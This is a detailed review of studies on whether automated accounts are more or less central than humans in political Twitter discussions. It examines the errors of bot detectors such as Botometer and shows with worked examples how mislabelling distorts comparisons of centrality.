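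*Down the bot hole* followed 943,126 accounts through a year of tweets about the midterms. The accounts and their labels apparently come from the same set, so the paper is not an independent confirmation. Hyperactive accounts, defined as those active for more than a day and averaging more than one tweet a day on the subject, made up 9% of the total and wrote 72% of the tweets. Of these hyperactive accounts, 38% were bots.

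Hyperactive bots averaged about 1,170 tweets each and hyperactive humans about 650, so the bots' strong position in the innermost cores is not clear evidence of an advantage over similarly active humans. The most embedded bots had also joined the discussion by February 2018, which gave them most of the year to accumulate connections.

Humans' lead among ordinary accounts is weaker evidence against the view that bots are disproportionately central than it first appears. The comparison uses each group's share of the accounts in a core, and ordinary humans outnumbered ordinary bots by almost five to one overall. Humans could therefore make up most of every core even if each human account were no more likely than a bot to reach it.

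### Whose posts people retweeted

The results so far depend heavily on bots' own activity. Retweets by humans are a better measure of the attention bots received. The table compares bots' share of accounts with the share of humans' retweets that went to bots' posts.

| Conversation | Bots among accounts | Bots among posts humans retweeted |
|---|---|---|
| US primaries, 2016 | 0.20% | 5.5% |
| Ukraine conflict, 2016 | 0.65% | 2.9% |
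| Turkish censorship, 2016 | 0.38% | 2.4% |
| US midterms, liberal side, six weeks | 17.5% | 14.1% |
| US midterms, conservative side, six weeks | 28.7% | 25.6% |
| US midterms, full year | 19.6% | More than a third |
| Italian election, 2018 | 13.4% | 43% |
| British election, 2019 | 7% | 0.7% |

The figures for the first three conversations are estimates. In the US primaries, for example, humans retweeting humans made up 84.9% of all retweets, and retweets by bots made up another 10.1%. The remaining 5% or so were humans retweeting bots, which is 5.5% of all retweets by humans. The British figure covers only unverified human accounts.

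The most striking evidence comes from the US primaries, where bots received more than 25 times as many human retweets as their share of accounts would suggest. However, the accounts counted as bots included *The Hill*, a news outlet, and the totals don't show whether a few such outlets attracted most of the retweets.

In the six-week midterm data, however, humans on both sides retweeted bots slightly less than one would expect from the bots' share of accounts. Luceri and colleagues stressed that conservative humans retweeted bots much more than liberal humans did, but bots also made up a larger share of accounts on the conservative side.

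Over the full year, bots received well more retweets than their share of accounts would suggest. They also wrote 37% of the original tweets, so people seem to have retweeted a bot's post about as readily as a human's. The bots gained attention by posting more, which is a different kind of activity from retweeting. However many posts an operator produces, people still have to choose to retweet them.

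Human attention was also concentrated on a small share of the bots, which average figures don't show. In Woolley and Guilbeault's data, humans retweeted 695 bots, but only 122 had more than one human retweeter. Those 122 averaged 40 human retweeters each. These numbers don't fit with the total of 15,904 humans that the researchers give for the same network, so they are only a rough guide. @TeamTrump, the official account of Donald Trump's campaign, was among the five most retweeted bots. It may have been classified as a bot because BotOrNot tends to label organisations as bots, which Woolley and Guilbeault illustrate with Barack Obama's account.

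The Italian finding that bots were almost twice as central as humans has the same weakness. *Influence of augmented humans in online interactions during voting events* covers about 966,000 tweets by 194,000 accounts, and a neural network classified the accounts using ten profile features. It labelled nine of the ten accounts with the most interactions as bots, but these were mainly news media and politicians. The finding does measure attention received, but a good deal of that attention probably went to newspapers and party leaders.

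### Every path a post could have taken

In *#DEBATENIGHT*, Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues (2018) tried to credit accounts for passing on other people's posts, which isn't possible with an ordinary retweet network. They collected 6.5 million tweets posted by 1.45 million accounts during the two hours around the first presidential debate on 26 September 2016.

In the example of Ana, Ben and Carla, the data alone can't show whether Carla got the post from Ana or from Ben. A post with four retweets has 24 possible routes, and the number grows so fast that nobody could list them all for a popular post. Rizoiu and colleagues instead estimated the probability that retweet *j* came directly from an earlier tweet *i*:

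$$p_{ij} = \frac{m_i\,e^{-r(t_j-t_i)}}{\sum_{k<j} m_k\,e^{-r(t_j-t_k)}}$$

Here *m<sub>i</sub>* is the number of followers of the account that posted tweet *i*, and *t* is the time of each tweet. The constant *r* sets how quickly a tweet loses its pull. An account is thus a likelier source if it has many followers and posted recently. The influence of tweet *i* on tweet *j* then follows from its influence on all the tweets in between:

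$$I_{ij} = \sum_{k=i}^{j-1} I_{ik}\,p_{kj}^2, \qquad I_{ii}=1$$

Suppose Ana has 300 followers, Ben has 900, and the time differences are negligible. Carla's retweet came from Ana with a probability of 0.25 and from Ben with a probability of 0.75. Ben's influence on Carla is 0.75², or 0.56. Ana's influence on her is 0.25² for the direct route plus 0.75² for the route through Ben, or 0.63. Ana also gets 1 for Ben's retweet, which must have come from her, so her post's total score is 1.63.

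In simulated cascades with known routes, the estimates agreed well with each user's true influence (rank correlation 0.88). The measure can also identify influential accounts with few followers. One account with no followers started a cascade of 58 tweets and ranked in the top 1% for influence. Among accounts in the top 1% for influence but the bottom 1% for followers, half had very high bot scores or had since been suspended.

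The researchers labelled 17,561 accounts with a BotOrNot score of at least 0.6 as bots, and compared them with 499,822 humans who scored 0.2 or less. The average bot was 2.5 times as influential as the average human. Bots that supported the Republicans were on average twice as influential as those that supported the Democrats. The comparison leaves out the accounts that scored between the two thresholds, which were about 60% of the total.

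Follower counts probably explain much of the gap in influence between bots and humans. The average bot had ten times as many followers as the average human, but the median bot had 190, compared with 253 for the median human. Rizoiu and colleagues concluded that some bots had very large followings and that people ignored most of the others. A typical bot may well have been no more influential than a typical human.

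The formula weights follower counts heavily. Because it squares the probabilities, an account gets little credit when a retweet could have come from many similar sources. If every account had the same number of followers and time made no difference, the original post could never score above about 2.7, even with a million retweets. A much higher score requires an account with far more followers than the others, or retweets that come soon after it posts. One actor with 10.8 million followers started no cascades but still ranked in the top 0.01%.

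It is less clear how much of the result comes from the bots posting often. The main text defines an account's influence as the average over its tweets, which extra posts wouldn't automatically raise, but an appendix defines it as the sum. The bots started more cascades and retweeted more than the humans, so a sum would favour them.

Rizoiu and colleagues warn against concluding that software posing as people dominated the debate, because many of the accounts labelled as bots may belong to organisations. They kept these accounts because they were interested in automation in general. That is reasonable, but organisations are also likely to have large followings, so a few could raise the bots' average considerably.

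### Human accounts surrounded by bots

Bots may also matter more for the position they give someone else than for their own. The Italian researchers looked for "augmented humans", people who use bots to increase their influence. They kept only strong ties (a retweet plus a reply or mention), as in the Catalan study. They counted a human account as augmented if it had at least three interactions in this reduced network and at least half of its neighbours were bots. They found 1,010 such accounts, or 12.7% of the humans in the network.

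The definition of an augmented human doesn't require the person to control the bots or even know about them. Many of the bots were accounts of newspapers and politicians, so someone who often retweeted and mentioned a few of these could qualify. The researchers checked this by removing the two communities built around news media, which changed the overall proportions of human and bot interactions by only about two percentage points. But they left the politicians in and didn't recount the augmented humans.

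The evidence that augmented humans were unusually influential is also weak. The researchers divided accounts into four categories by whether their follower count and cascade speed were above or below the human median. They gave three of the categories names that suggest influence, and 67% of augmented humans fell into one of those three. About 75% of all humans would do so if the two features were unrelated.

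In a much more convincing case, an account with fewer than 100 followers started the largest cascade in the collection, with 4,313 retweets. In the reduced network, the account had ties to about 2,700 bots and only 55 humans. If each of those bots retweeted the post once, they produced more than 60% of the cascade. The group formed a star, with the human account in the middle and the bots around it.

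## The case that bot labels are too unreliable for the comparison

Researchers who find bots at the edge of a network and those who find them near its centre both rely on detectors to label accounts. Critics argue that detectors mistake so many people for bots, and miss so many bots, that comparing the two groups reveals little about either. Labelling errors could hide a real difference in centrality, or create a false one if the detector tends to mislabel especially popular or obscure people.

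### Botometer's errors on known accounts

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested version 3 of Botometer on accounts that were mostly already known to be human or bot. The humans included members of the German parliament and the US Congress. The bots included 27 in German and more than 900 others that mostly described themselves as bots. They also added a collection of bots and humans that Botometer's developers had labelled and used for training. The researchers requested scores for every account each day from 3 March to 2 June 2019, and could use 4,134 accounts.

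Botometer separated US politicians from self-described bots well, with an AUC of 0.93, but the AUC was only 0.77 when German politicians replaced the US politicians.

An AUC doesn't show how many flagged accounts are human when bots are rare. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore resampled their data so that bots made up 15% of accounts, matching a published estimate for Twitter as a whole. They then applied the threshold of 0.76 that Keller and Klinger had used to count bots among the followers of German parties.

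| Accounts tested | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All five collections | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| German politicians and self-described bots | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Even with a high threshold in the German test, about three quarters of the accounts Botometer flagged as bots belonged to politicians, and it missed nine in ten of the actual bots.

The labels also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the self-described bots scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another. The same happened to 7.4% of German politicians and 0.6% of US politicians. Two teams that scored the same accounts in different weeks could label noticeably different groups as bots.

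Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might have automated part of their activity. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians who scored above 0.76 and found automation in only one, whose Facebook posts also went out on Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. An election dataset contains only accounts that posted during the campaign, so false positives of this kind may be less common there.

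The developers also released version 4, which Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agreed was better overall. Yang and colleagues list the accounts from this test among version 4's training data. Training on them should help Botometer recognise politicians, but they can no longer be used to test it independently. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer flagged 47% of US Congress members as bots in April 2018 but only 0.4% in May 2019. They suspect that the developers had meanwhile added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the AUC of 0.93 for US politicians overstates how well Botometer distinguishes politicians it hasn't been trained on from bots.

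### What hand checks found

Tests on politicians' accounts can't show how well a detector performs on the ordinary accounts in a political discussion. Gallwitz and Kreil therefore examined accounts that Botometer had flagged in two realistic settings.

Gallwitz and Kreil first repeated Keller and Klinger's study, which had reported that the share of bots among followers of seven German parties rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 campaign. Using the same threshold in May 2019, they found that 270,572 of 521,991 followers, or 52%, were flagged as bots. They sorted the flagged accounts by score, took every 2,500th, and examined the timing of its posts, the software that sent them and its conversations with others. They judged none of these 109 accounts to be a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once. Rodič still cites the increase to 9.9% as a finding.

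The second test is closer to a network study, because every account had posted about the topic. Using Botometer with a threshold of 0.5, Dunn and colleagues had classified 197,971 accounts as bots, out of 5.1 million that tweeted about vaccines. They shared the list, and Gallwitz and Kreil drew 132 accounts from it. Of the 121 that still existed, 116 showed no sign of automation, and many belonged to identifiable people, including a paediatrician in California and an economist at the RAND Corporation. The other five used some automation. They included a feed of research jobs and an account that retweeted anything tagged #GreenEnergy, and none spread criticism of vaccines.

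On these figures, Botometer's precision was 4%, even if every account with any automation counts as a bot. It would have been only 12% if all eleven missing accounts had also been bots.

Gallwitz and Kreil also cite two other teams that checked Botometer's labels by hand. One found no bots among 500 accounts that discussed masks during the pandemic, although Botometer had flagged 29 of them. The other team, which was studying vaccine opinions, checked 68 flagged accounts and found that one was automated.

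They also object to the way researchers choose thresholds. The ideal classifier labels an account with features *x* as a bot when

$$p(\text{bot})\,p(x\mid\text{bot}) > (1-p(\text{bot}))\,p(x\mid\text{human})$$

Whether an account is more likely a bot or a human depends partly on the share of bots in the population. Suppose an account's features are nine times as common among bots as among humans. If 15% of accounts are bots, the account is more likely a bot, since 0.15 × 9 is greater than 0.85. If 5% are bots, it is more likely a human, since 0.05 × 9 is less than 0.95. Lowering the score threshold for labeling an account a bot has the same effect as assuming that bots are more common. Researchers who expect many bots may therefore choose a low threshold and label more accounts as bots.

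In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023), Cresci, Yang, Menczer and colleagues reject much of this criticism. Yang and Menczer helped develop Botometer. The group counts any partly automated account as a bot, and accuses Gallwitz and Kreil of labelling as human some accounts that are partly automated, such as news feeds and accounts that cross-post through apps. They add that public figures, whose staff often run their accounts, are not typical users. They also object that Gallwitz and Kreil call the whole field "fundamentally flawed" after testing a single detector.

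The last objection is fair, because hand checks of Botometer don't test other detectors such as DeBot, which looks for synchronised posting. The argument about definitions is less persuasive in the vaccine case, because Gallwitz and Kreil reported partly automated accounts separately and found only five. The result would hold under a broader definition only if most of the other 116 accounts were also partly automated. Gallwitz and Kreil may have missed some well-disguised bots, but this is unlikely for people whose names and jobs they could confirm elsewhere.

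Cresci and colleagues also point to several cases in which platforms removed accounts that researchers had identified as malicious bots, or independently removed accounts in line with researchers' findings. These cases show that some methods find real bots, but they don't establish the precision of a list of 200,000 accounts. Cresci and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the labels by hand in every study.

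### Why detectors do well on benchmarks

In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023), Hays, Schutzman and colleagues investigated why bot detectors with nearly perfect test results do badly on other data. They trained decision trees at most four levels deep on public datasets of labelled accounts. On most datasets, these trees came within five percentage points of the best published accuracy.

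In one popular collection of labeled accounts from 2017, a single question, such as whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake", was enough to tell bots from humans with 98% accuracy. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which a program replied to people who had mentioned an earthquake. A detector trained on this collection could therefore learn how the researchers had found the humans without learning anything useful about bots.

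TwiBot-20, which Mendoza and colleagues used to train their detector for Chile, has a similar problem. Classifying its accounts only by whether Twitter had verified them gives 82% accuracy, five percentage points below the best detector. The dataset was built starting from well-known users, and verified accounts were automatically labelled as human.

Hays and colleagues tested a random forest on each of ten collections of labeled accounts after training it on the other nine. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans labeled correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. The forests scored between 0.52 and 0.62 on seven collections and between 0.77 and 0.84 on the other three. The researchers attribute the higher scores to accounts shared with other collections or to similar collection methods. These forests used at most four numbers from each profile,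 so a full detector might do better.

Combining collections of the same type of bot may not solve the problem. A short decision tree identified, with 97% accuracy, which of seven collections a spam bot came from, which suggests that each collection covers only a narrow range of spam bots.

Hays and colleagues use simple rules, each trained on one collection, to expose shortcuts in the data. They do not recommend the rules as detectors. Cresci and colleagues call it unfair to compare such a rule with a detector designed for many kinds of account, but the comparison is reasonable for exposing shortcuts.

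Cresci and colleagues reply more convincingly that the shortcuts arise because operators create bots in groups, and bots with the same operator and purpose resemble one another. Any collection will reflect the groups its compilers happened to find, and nobody can draw a random sample of all bots because many remain hidden. This is a good defence of the people who collected the data, but it makes the problem worse for an election study, since the next campaign's bots may come from a group that no collection includes. The guide *Social Bots* acknowledges that recent versions of Botometer still have this difficulty.

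Cresci and colleagues also note that Hays and colleagues tested only supervised detectors, which learn from labelled accounts, and that earlier researchers had already reported that these detectors fail to generalise. Cresci and colleagues agree that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem".

### Three detectors on the same election

Schuchard and Crooks compared Botometer, Bot-hunter and DeBot on 43.5 million tweets by 3.2 million accounts from the four weeks before the US midterm elections of 6 November 2018. At least one detector labelled 254,492 accounts (7.95%) as bots, with a threshold of 0.8 for Botometer and Bot-hunter. These accounts wrote 13% of the tweets.

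| Detector | Accounts labelled as bots | Share of all accounts | Share of all retweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBot | 20,605 | 0.64% | 5.5% |
| Botometer | 121,780 | 3.80% | 2.5% |
| Bot-hunter | 130,553 | 4.08% | 6.4% |

The paper's text gives 6.26% as the share of accounts that Bot-hunter labelled as bots, but its table gives that figure as the share of tweets those accounts wrote.

All three detectors agreed on only eight accounts. About 93% of the labelled accounts had a label from just one detector. Schuchard and Crooks measured the overlap between each pair with the Jaccard index, the number of accounts that both detectors labelled divided by the number that either labelled:

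| Pair | Accounts in common | Published overlap |
|---|---|---|
| DeBot and Botometer | 388 | 0.3% |
| DeBot and Bot-hunter | 1,477 | 1.1% |
| Botometer and Bot-hunter | 16,565 | 7.6% |

Recalculating from the account totals gives slightly lower overlaps, of at most 7.0%. DeBot and Botometer agreed less often than chance would predict. Botometer flagged 3.8% of all accounts but less than 2% of those DeBot flagged.

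Schuchard and Crooks conclude that the detectors find different kinds of bots, and Cresci and colleagues also consider it a misconception that one detector can find every kind. This is plausible, given how differently the detectors work. The strict threshold also limits agreement, because it makes each detector miss more bots. If two detectors never labeled a human as a bot but each found a random fifth of all bots, both would find the same 4% of bots, and at least one would find 36%. Both would therefore flag only 11% of the accounts flagged by either.

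The low overlap therefore doesn't show how many labels were wrong, but it does mean that a study using only one detector probably counts as human many bots that the others would find. Counting every account that any detector labels a bot would reduce that problem, but it would also include the false positives from all three. Requiring all three to agree would leave eight bots to study.

The choice of detector also affected which bots looked central. Accounts that DeBot labeled as bots held more than 20% of the top 25 and top 100 places by out-degree. Those that Botometer labeled held at least 50% more of the top places by eigenvector centrality than those labeled by either of the other two detectors. No bot in the top 50 on any of the four centrality measures was labeled by more than one detector.

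The three detectors gave more similar results for in-degree and PageRank, with each labelling few of the top-ranked accounts as bots. Being retweeted raises an account's PageRank in this network, so the result supports the view that bots seldom receive much attention from well-placed accounts, whichever detector one uses.

### How errors change a centrality ratio

A simple example shows how labelling errors affect a comparison of averages. Of 1,000 accounts, 100 are bots with an average centrality of 1, and 900 are humans with an average of 1.8, the same ratio as in Catalonia. A detector finds 90 of the bots but also flags 90 humans. If its errors have nothing to do with centrality, the labelled groups have these averages:

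- Accounts labelled as bots: (90 × 1 + 90 × 1.8) / 180 = 1.40
- Accounts labelled as human: (810 × 1.8 + 10 × 1) / 820 = 1.79

The ratio shrinks from 1.8 to about 1.28, even though the detector finds 90% of bots and correctly labels 90% of humans. Nearly all of the drop comes from the group labeled as bots, where half the accounts are human. The ten missed bots barely affect the group labeled as human, which contains 810 human accounts.

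More generally, if *p* is the detector's precision and *q* is the share of accounts labelled human that really are human, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (p+q-1) \times \text{true gap}$$

In the example, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.988, so the gap of 0.8 shrinks to 0.39. Random errors like these can hide a difference, but they can't reverse it unless bots are more common among accounts labelled human than among accounts labelled bot.

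Errors that fall on popular accounts can reverse it. Suppose ten of the 900 humans are news outlets with a centrality of 50 each, and the other 890 average about 1.26, which keeps the human average at 1.8. The detector still finds 90 bots and flags 90 humans. If it flags one outlet, which is what chance would predict, the averages are the same as before. If it flags three, they change places:

| Errors | Labelled human | Labelled bot | Ratio |
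|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 90 humans, including one outlet | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| 90 humans, including three outlets | 1.67 | 1.94 | 0.86 |

Mislabelling two news outlets as bots makes bots look more central than people, although a true bot is still much less central than the average human. The number of bots in the top 50 is even more sensitive to such errors, since each mislabelled newspaper adds one to the count.

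Botometer has wrongly labelled genuine accounts as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil found that in May 2019 it flagged 17.7% of the Reuters journalists they tested and 35.9% of staff at the German news agency dpa. In January 2021 it flagged @Reuters and @POTUS, the US president's official account.

Mislabelling very active people as bots raises the bot group's average on measures that increase with retweeting, such as out-degree and k-core level, but has little effect on its PageRank. Researchers who checked accounts discussing masks used the term "hyper-active tweeters" for many of the people Botometer had wrongly flagged.

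The same arithmetic applies to the Catalan result. In cross-validation, the classifier labelled 12% of humans as bots. At that rate, mislabelled people would have made up more than three quarters of the accounts labelled as bots in the network's core. If those people had been as central as other humans in the core, accounts labelled as human could not have been more than about 1.3 times as central as accounts labelled as bots, even if true bots had no centrality at all. Stella and colleagues measured a ratio of about 1.8. Either the classifier was more accurate in the core than in testing, or the people it mislabelled were less central than other people.

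### When a detector measures popularity

Many detectors use popularity, or something closely related to it, to label accounts as bot or human. If a researcher then finds that bots are unpopular, that result is partly a product of how the detector assigned the labels.

A detector that flags obscure accounts more often than popular ones can make bots look less central than humans even when they are equally central. Suppose a network has 100 bots and 900 humans. Half of each group is obscure, with a centrality of 1, and the other half is popular, with a centrality of 3, so both groups average 2. The detector flags 90% of the obscure bots and 50% of the popular ones, along with 18% of the obscure humans and 2% of the popular ones. The accounts labelled as bots then average 1.43 and those labelled as humans average 2.11, so humans appear about one and a half times as central.

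The main network studies used these detectors:

| Detector | Studies | Inputs related to centrality |
|---|---|---|
| Botometer or BotOrNot | Bessi and Ferrara; Woolley and Guilbeault; Shao and colleagues; Rizoiu and colleagues; Luceri and colleagues; Bruno and colleagues | Retweet-network statistics, followers of an account's contacts, tweet rate |
| BotometerLite | Pastor-Galindo and colleagues | Number of followers, how fast it grows, ratio of followers to friends |
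| Logistic regression | Stella and colleagues | Ten profile features |
| Neural network | The study of Italy's 2018 election | Ten profile features |
| DeBot | Schuchard and colleagues | Number and timing of posts |

A Twitter profile contains few numbers besides follower, friend and tweet counts, so the two sets of ten profile features probably include measures of popularity. The concern applies most clearly to the low PageRank of likely bots in Spain, because BotometerLite uses follower counts directly.

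DeBot has the opposite bias, because it finds only very active accounts. This may largely explain why Schuchard and colleagues found so many bots among the accounts with the highest out-degree.

The choice of inputs can't explain all the disagreement between studies. Bruno and colleagues used Botometer and found bots at the edge of the network in Britain, while Luceri and colleagues, using the same tool, found conservative bots near the centre in the United States. Popularity features also can't explain why few of DeBot's bots reached the top places by PageRank in the 2018 midterms, because DeBot doesn't use follower counts or network position. That result is some of the better evidence that bots really do get little attention from prominent accounts. However, it covers only the top places, so it can't confirm the size of an average gap such as the one in Catalonia.

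### Accounts written by language models

Today's language models are a problem for anyone who wants to repeat the comparison on X. In a July 2025 revision of their paper, Cresci and colleagues write that AI-powered bots evade current detection models, and they cite researchers who doubt that bot detection will remain possible in the long term. Most of the network data predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so today's language models can't be responsible for the labelling errors in studies that used those data.

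If detectors miss these bots but keep flagging the same people, the labelled groups become nearly equal in average centrality. In the example with 1,000 accounts, suppose the detector finds only 20 of the 100 bots and still flags 90 typical humans. Labelled humans then average 1.73 and labelled bots 1.65, a ratio of 1.04. A researcher could easily conclude that bots and humans were equally central, although the true ratio was 1.8. False positives may also rise because people use the same models to write their own posts, so polished or formulaic wording is a weaker sign of automation.

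Cresci and colleagues point out that the end of free access to X's data makes it harder for researchers to retrain their detectors. They add that it hardly affects bot operators, who can run accounts through disposable or virtual phones without using the API.

Newer detectors such as *TRACE-Bot* and those based on graph neural networks rely less on wording. But the more a detector learns from an account's connections, the less suitable its labels are for comparing centrality. Cresci and colleagues cite proposals to shift some effort from labelling bots to finding coordinated groups. A study of coordination could compare the centrality of coordinated and uncoordinated accounts without deciding which are bots, but it would not show how central bots are compared with humans.

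## Which human accounts bots are compared with, and how

Two researchers could agree on every bot label and still disagree about whether bots are central, because the result depends on which humans they compare with the bots and on whether they look at averages, typical accounts or the top of a ranking. Most of these studies put a newspaper with a million followers in the same human group as someone who retweeted a single post. A bot may well get fewer retweets than the newspaper and more than the person.

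### Three groups of accounts in two protests

In *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021) separated prominent accounts from the rest. They studied the 2017 Catalan referendum and the Yellow Vests, a French movement for economic justice that began in late 2018. They collected tweets by hashtag over a few weeks of each event and estimate that they missed less than 1% of the matching tweets. About 630,000 accounts took part in the Catalan discussion and 880,000 in the French one.

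The researchers trained a classifier on public collections of bots and humans, and used it to find accounts that behaved like bots. They then checked which accounts had Twitter's verification badge. The proportions were similar in both countries:

| Group | Definition | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Media | Bot-like and verified | 0.5% (2,958 in Catalonia, 4,117 in France) |
| Bots | Bot-like and not verified | About 40% |
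| Humans | All other accounts | About 60% |

The "media" group includes journalists and public figures as well as news organisations. It excludes verified accounts that did not behave like bots. These count as human, so the human group may still contain some politicians and reporters.

A bot share of 40% is higher than the shares found in the other election studies. Detectors often flag ordinary people, so some of the accounts labeled as bots were probably human. González-Bailón and De Domenico tested their classifier on a separate dataset and found the results satisfactory, but they warn that its performance on unfamiliar accounts is still an open problem.

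### Who received the retweets

The researchers measured centrality mainly by the number of retweets an account received. To test whether a group received more retweets than expected by chance, they kept the network fixed and shuffled the group labels among the accounts, so each group kept its size but had random members. They then recalculated each group's retweets. If the real figure lies far outside the range of the shuffled ones, the group's position is unlikely to be due to chance.

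In the shuffled networks, each group's share of the retweets equals, on average, its share of the accounts. Media accounts received a far larger share than this in both protests, and humans received a significantly smaller one. Bots made more retweets than in the shuffled networks, but they did not receive significantly more.

Humans fall short partly because a tiny group takes much more than its share, so the other groups together must get less than theirs. For example, in a discussion with 1,000 accounts in roughly the proportions above, five media accounts might receive 80 retweets each, while 400 bots average 2.2 and 595 humans average 2.

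| Group | Retweets expected from shuffling | Retweets received |
|---|---|---|
| Media | 12 | 400 |
| Bots | 988 | 880 |
| Humans | 1,470 | 1,190 |

Bots and humans both fall below the level expected by chance, even though the average bot receives 10% more retweets than the average human. Comparing each group with chance therefore can't show whether bots or ordinary humans are more central.

González-Bailón and De Domenico compared the groups directly using regressions that held constant an account's number of followers, the number of accounts it followed and the number of retweets it made. Media accounts were still far more central than bots or humans, while bots were only slightly more central than humans. Labelling errors could have reduced a larger difference between bots and humans, or created this small one.

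The researchers then repeated the analysis for individual tweets. One account may write hundreds of tweets, so they used a mixed-effects model, which gives each account its own baseline and avoids treating its tweets as independent evidence. They also controlled for followers, friends and whether the tweet was worded positively or negatively. Bots' tweets received more retweets than humans' tweets but fewer than media accounts' tweets. Negative tweets received slightly more retweets than positive ones.

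Few pairs of accounts retweeted each other, and most of those that did were human, so bots do not seem to have gained their small lead by retweeting one another.

The paper places bots between two kinds of account, although its title could suggest that they act from the edge of the network. FBK's *Surprise* (2021), a summary from De Domenico's institute, reports under the same title that verified accounts were more visible than bots and that bots attracted more attention than humans. The media accounts did not dominate the discussion as a whole, because there were so few of them that they wrote only a small fraction of the tweets and attracted only a small fraction of the retweets.

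### Whether bots lifted news outlets

González-Bailón and De Domenico also asked whether bots had made some news outlets more prominent on Twitter than elsewhere. They used data from Comscore, which measures web audiences, on the share of each country's internet users who visited each news site during the months of the protests. The most popular site reached 41% of users in France and 66% in Spain. The researchers found Twitter accounts for 126 of the 177 French outlets and 73 of the 149 Spanish ones.

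Outlets with large web audiences tended to have many Twitter followers, but in both countries the correlation between an outlet's rank by web audience and its rank by retweets about the protests was very low. Some mismatch is to be expected, because people visit an outlet's website for all the subjects it covers, while these retweets concern only the protests.

Outlets that ranked higher on Twitter than on the web also had more bots retweeting them, but this relationship disappeared when the researchers used the percentage of retweeters that were bots instead of the number. Popular outlets have more retweeters of every kind, so a higher bot count doesn't by itself show that bots raised an outlet's ranking. For example, an outlet with 400 bots among 1,000 retweeters has ten times as many bots as one with 40 among 100, yet bots are 40% of the retweeters in both cases. Most outlets had more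 humans than bots among their retweeters.

Tweets from outlets with a measurable web audience received fewer retweets than those of other media accounts, especially in Catalonia. Many of these other accounts belonged to journalists, public figures and representatives of civil society. The media group's lead over bots in centrality therefore did not come only from a few large newspapers.

### One referendum, two results

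De Domenico had also worked on the 2018 study of the Catalan referendum, which found human accounts 1.8 times as central as bots. The two studies overlap in subject and dates but differ in almost every other choice:

| | Stella and colleagues | González-Bailón and De Domenico |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts collected | 523,000 | About 630,000 |
| Network | Core of 12,000 accounts with strong ties | Largest connected part of the retweet network |
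| Measure | Average PageRank | Retweets received |
| Verified accounts | No separate group | Separate group if bot-like |
| Bots among all accounts | Nearly a third | About 40% |
| Result | Humans well ahead of bots | Media far ahead, bots slightly ahead of humans |

The treatment of verified accounts could reverse the result by itself. In the example with 1,000 accounts, everything depends on where the five media accounts go:

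| Where the media accounts go | Average human | Average bot | Which group leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate group | 2.0 | 2.2 | Bots, by 1.1 to 1 |
| The human group | 2.65 | 2.2 | Humans, by 1.2 to 1 |
| The bot group | 2.0 | 3.16 | Bots, by 1.6 to 1 |

In the 2018 study by Stella and colleagues, most verified accounts were probably in the human group. The study's classifier followed the one in Ferrara's *Disinformation and Social Bot Operations*, and its *Supplementary Information* (2018) reuses his explanation of why he built it. Ferrara used ten profile features, including the verification badge, and took verified accounts to be human beyond doubt. Newspapers and politicians with a badge would therefore have raised the human average.

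By contrast, the neural network in the Italian election study labelled prominent news outlets and politicians as bots, which helps explain why the study found bots more central than humans. Yet the paper, *Influence of augmented humans in online interactions during voting events*, lists the same ten features, including the badge, and credits them to the French and Catalan studies. De Domenico worked on all three studies, which each treated prominent accounts differently and found a different order of centrality.

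Even so, moving the verified accounts may not be enough to explain the Catalan reversal. The 2018 core had roughly 10,700 human accounts. If 300 of them were media accounts, those 300 would need to have held about 45% of the human group's PageRank, or 28 times as much each as the average bot, for their removal to lower the human average to that of the bots. This is possible in a network with a few very large hubs, but media accounts attracted only a small fraction of retweets in the 2021 data, so another difference between the studies probably contributed.

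The most likely explanation is the restriction to strong ties. If 500 people retweet a bot's headlines but never reply to it or mention it, the bot receives at least 500 retweets in the 2021 network but no ties from those people in the 2018 core. People who take part in conversations do not have this disadvantage. But the restriction also removed a larger share of bots than of humans, and the remaining bots were presumably the more successful ones, which should have narrowed the humans' lead.

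PageRank could also rank bots lower if their retweeters each retweet many accounts. For example, if a bot has ten retweeters who each retweet 100 accounts equally often, it gets a tenth as much PageRank from all ten combined as an account gets from one equally central retweeter who retweets nobody else.

The classifiers may have labelled many of the same accounts differently. If the 2021 classifier labelled a larger number of very active people as bots, that would have raised the bot group's average number of retweets. The regressions control for how many retweets an account made but not for how many original posts it wrote, and accounts that post more give others more to retweet.

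The best way to find the cause would be to keep one dataset and change one choice at a time. A researcher could take the 2018 core, separate out verified accounts, and recalculate the average PageRank of bots and the remaining humans. If humans still had the higher average, the researcher could extend the calculation to the whole retweet network, and then replace PageRank with retweets received. Repeating these steps with the other study's labels would show how much the result depends on the classifier. González-Bailón and De Domenico have archived their data and code publicly, so part of this work may not require new data.

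### What an average PageRank means

Schuchard and Crooks object to averaging PageRank scores. They write that PageRank cannot produce an "average global interpretation", and cite the 2018 Catalan study as an attempt to produce one. They argue that researchers should compare ranks instead, because PageRank puts accounts in order. They therefore counted the bots among the top 25, 100, 500 and 1,000 accounts.

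An average can mislead because one very central account can raise it. For example, a network might have 100 bots, each with a centrality of 1, and 100 human accounts, of which 99 have a centrality of 1 and one has a centrality of 81. The humans would average 1.8 and the bots 1, the same ratio as in Catalonia, even though 99 of the 100 humans are only as central as the bots.

Randomly shuffling the bot and human labels would reveal this problem. The account with a centrality of 81 would be in the human group in half of the shuffles and in the bot group in the other half, so one group would always lead by 1.8 to 1. Because chance produces this gap so easily, it is no evidence that bots and humans differ in general. The same test on the 2018 core would show whether its ratio could have come from a few accounts.

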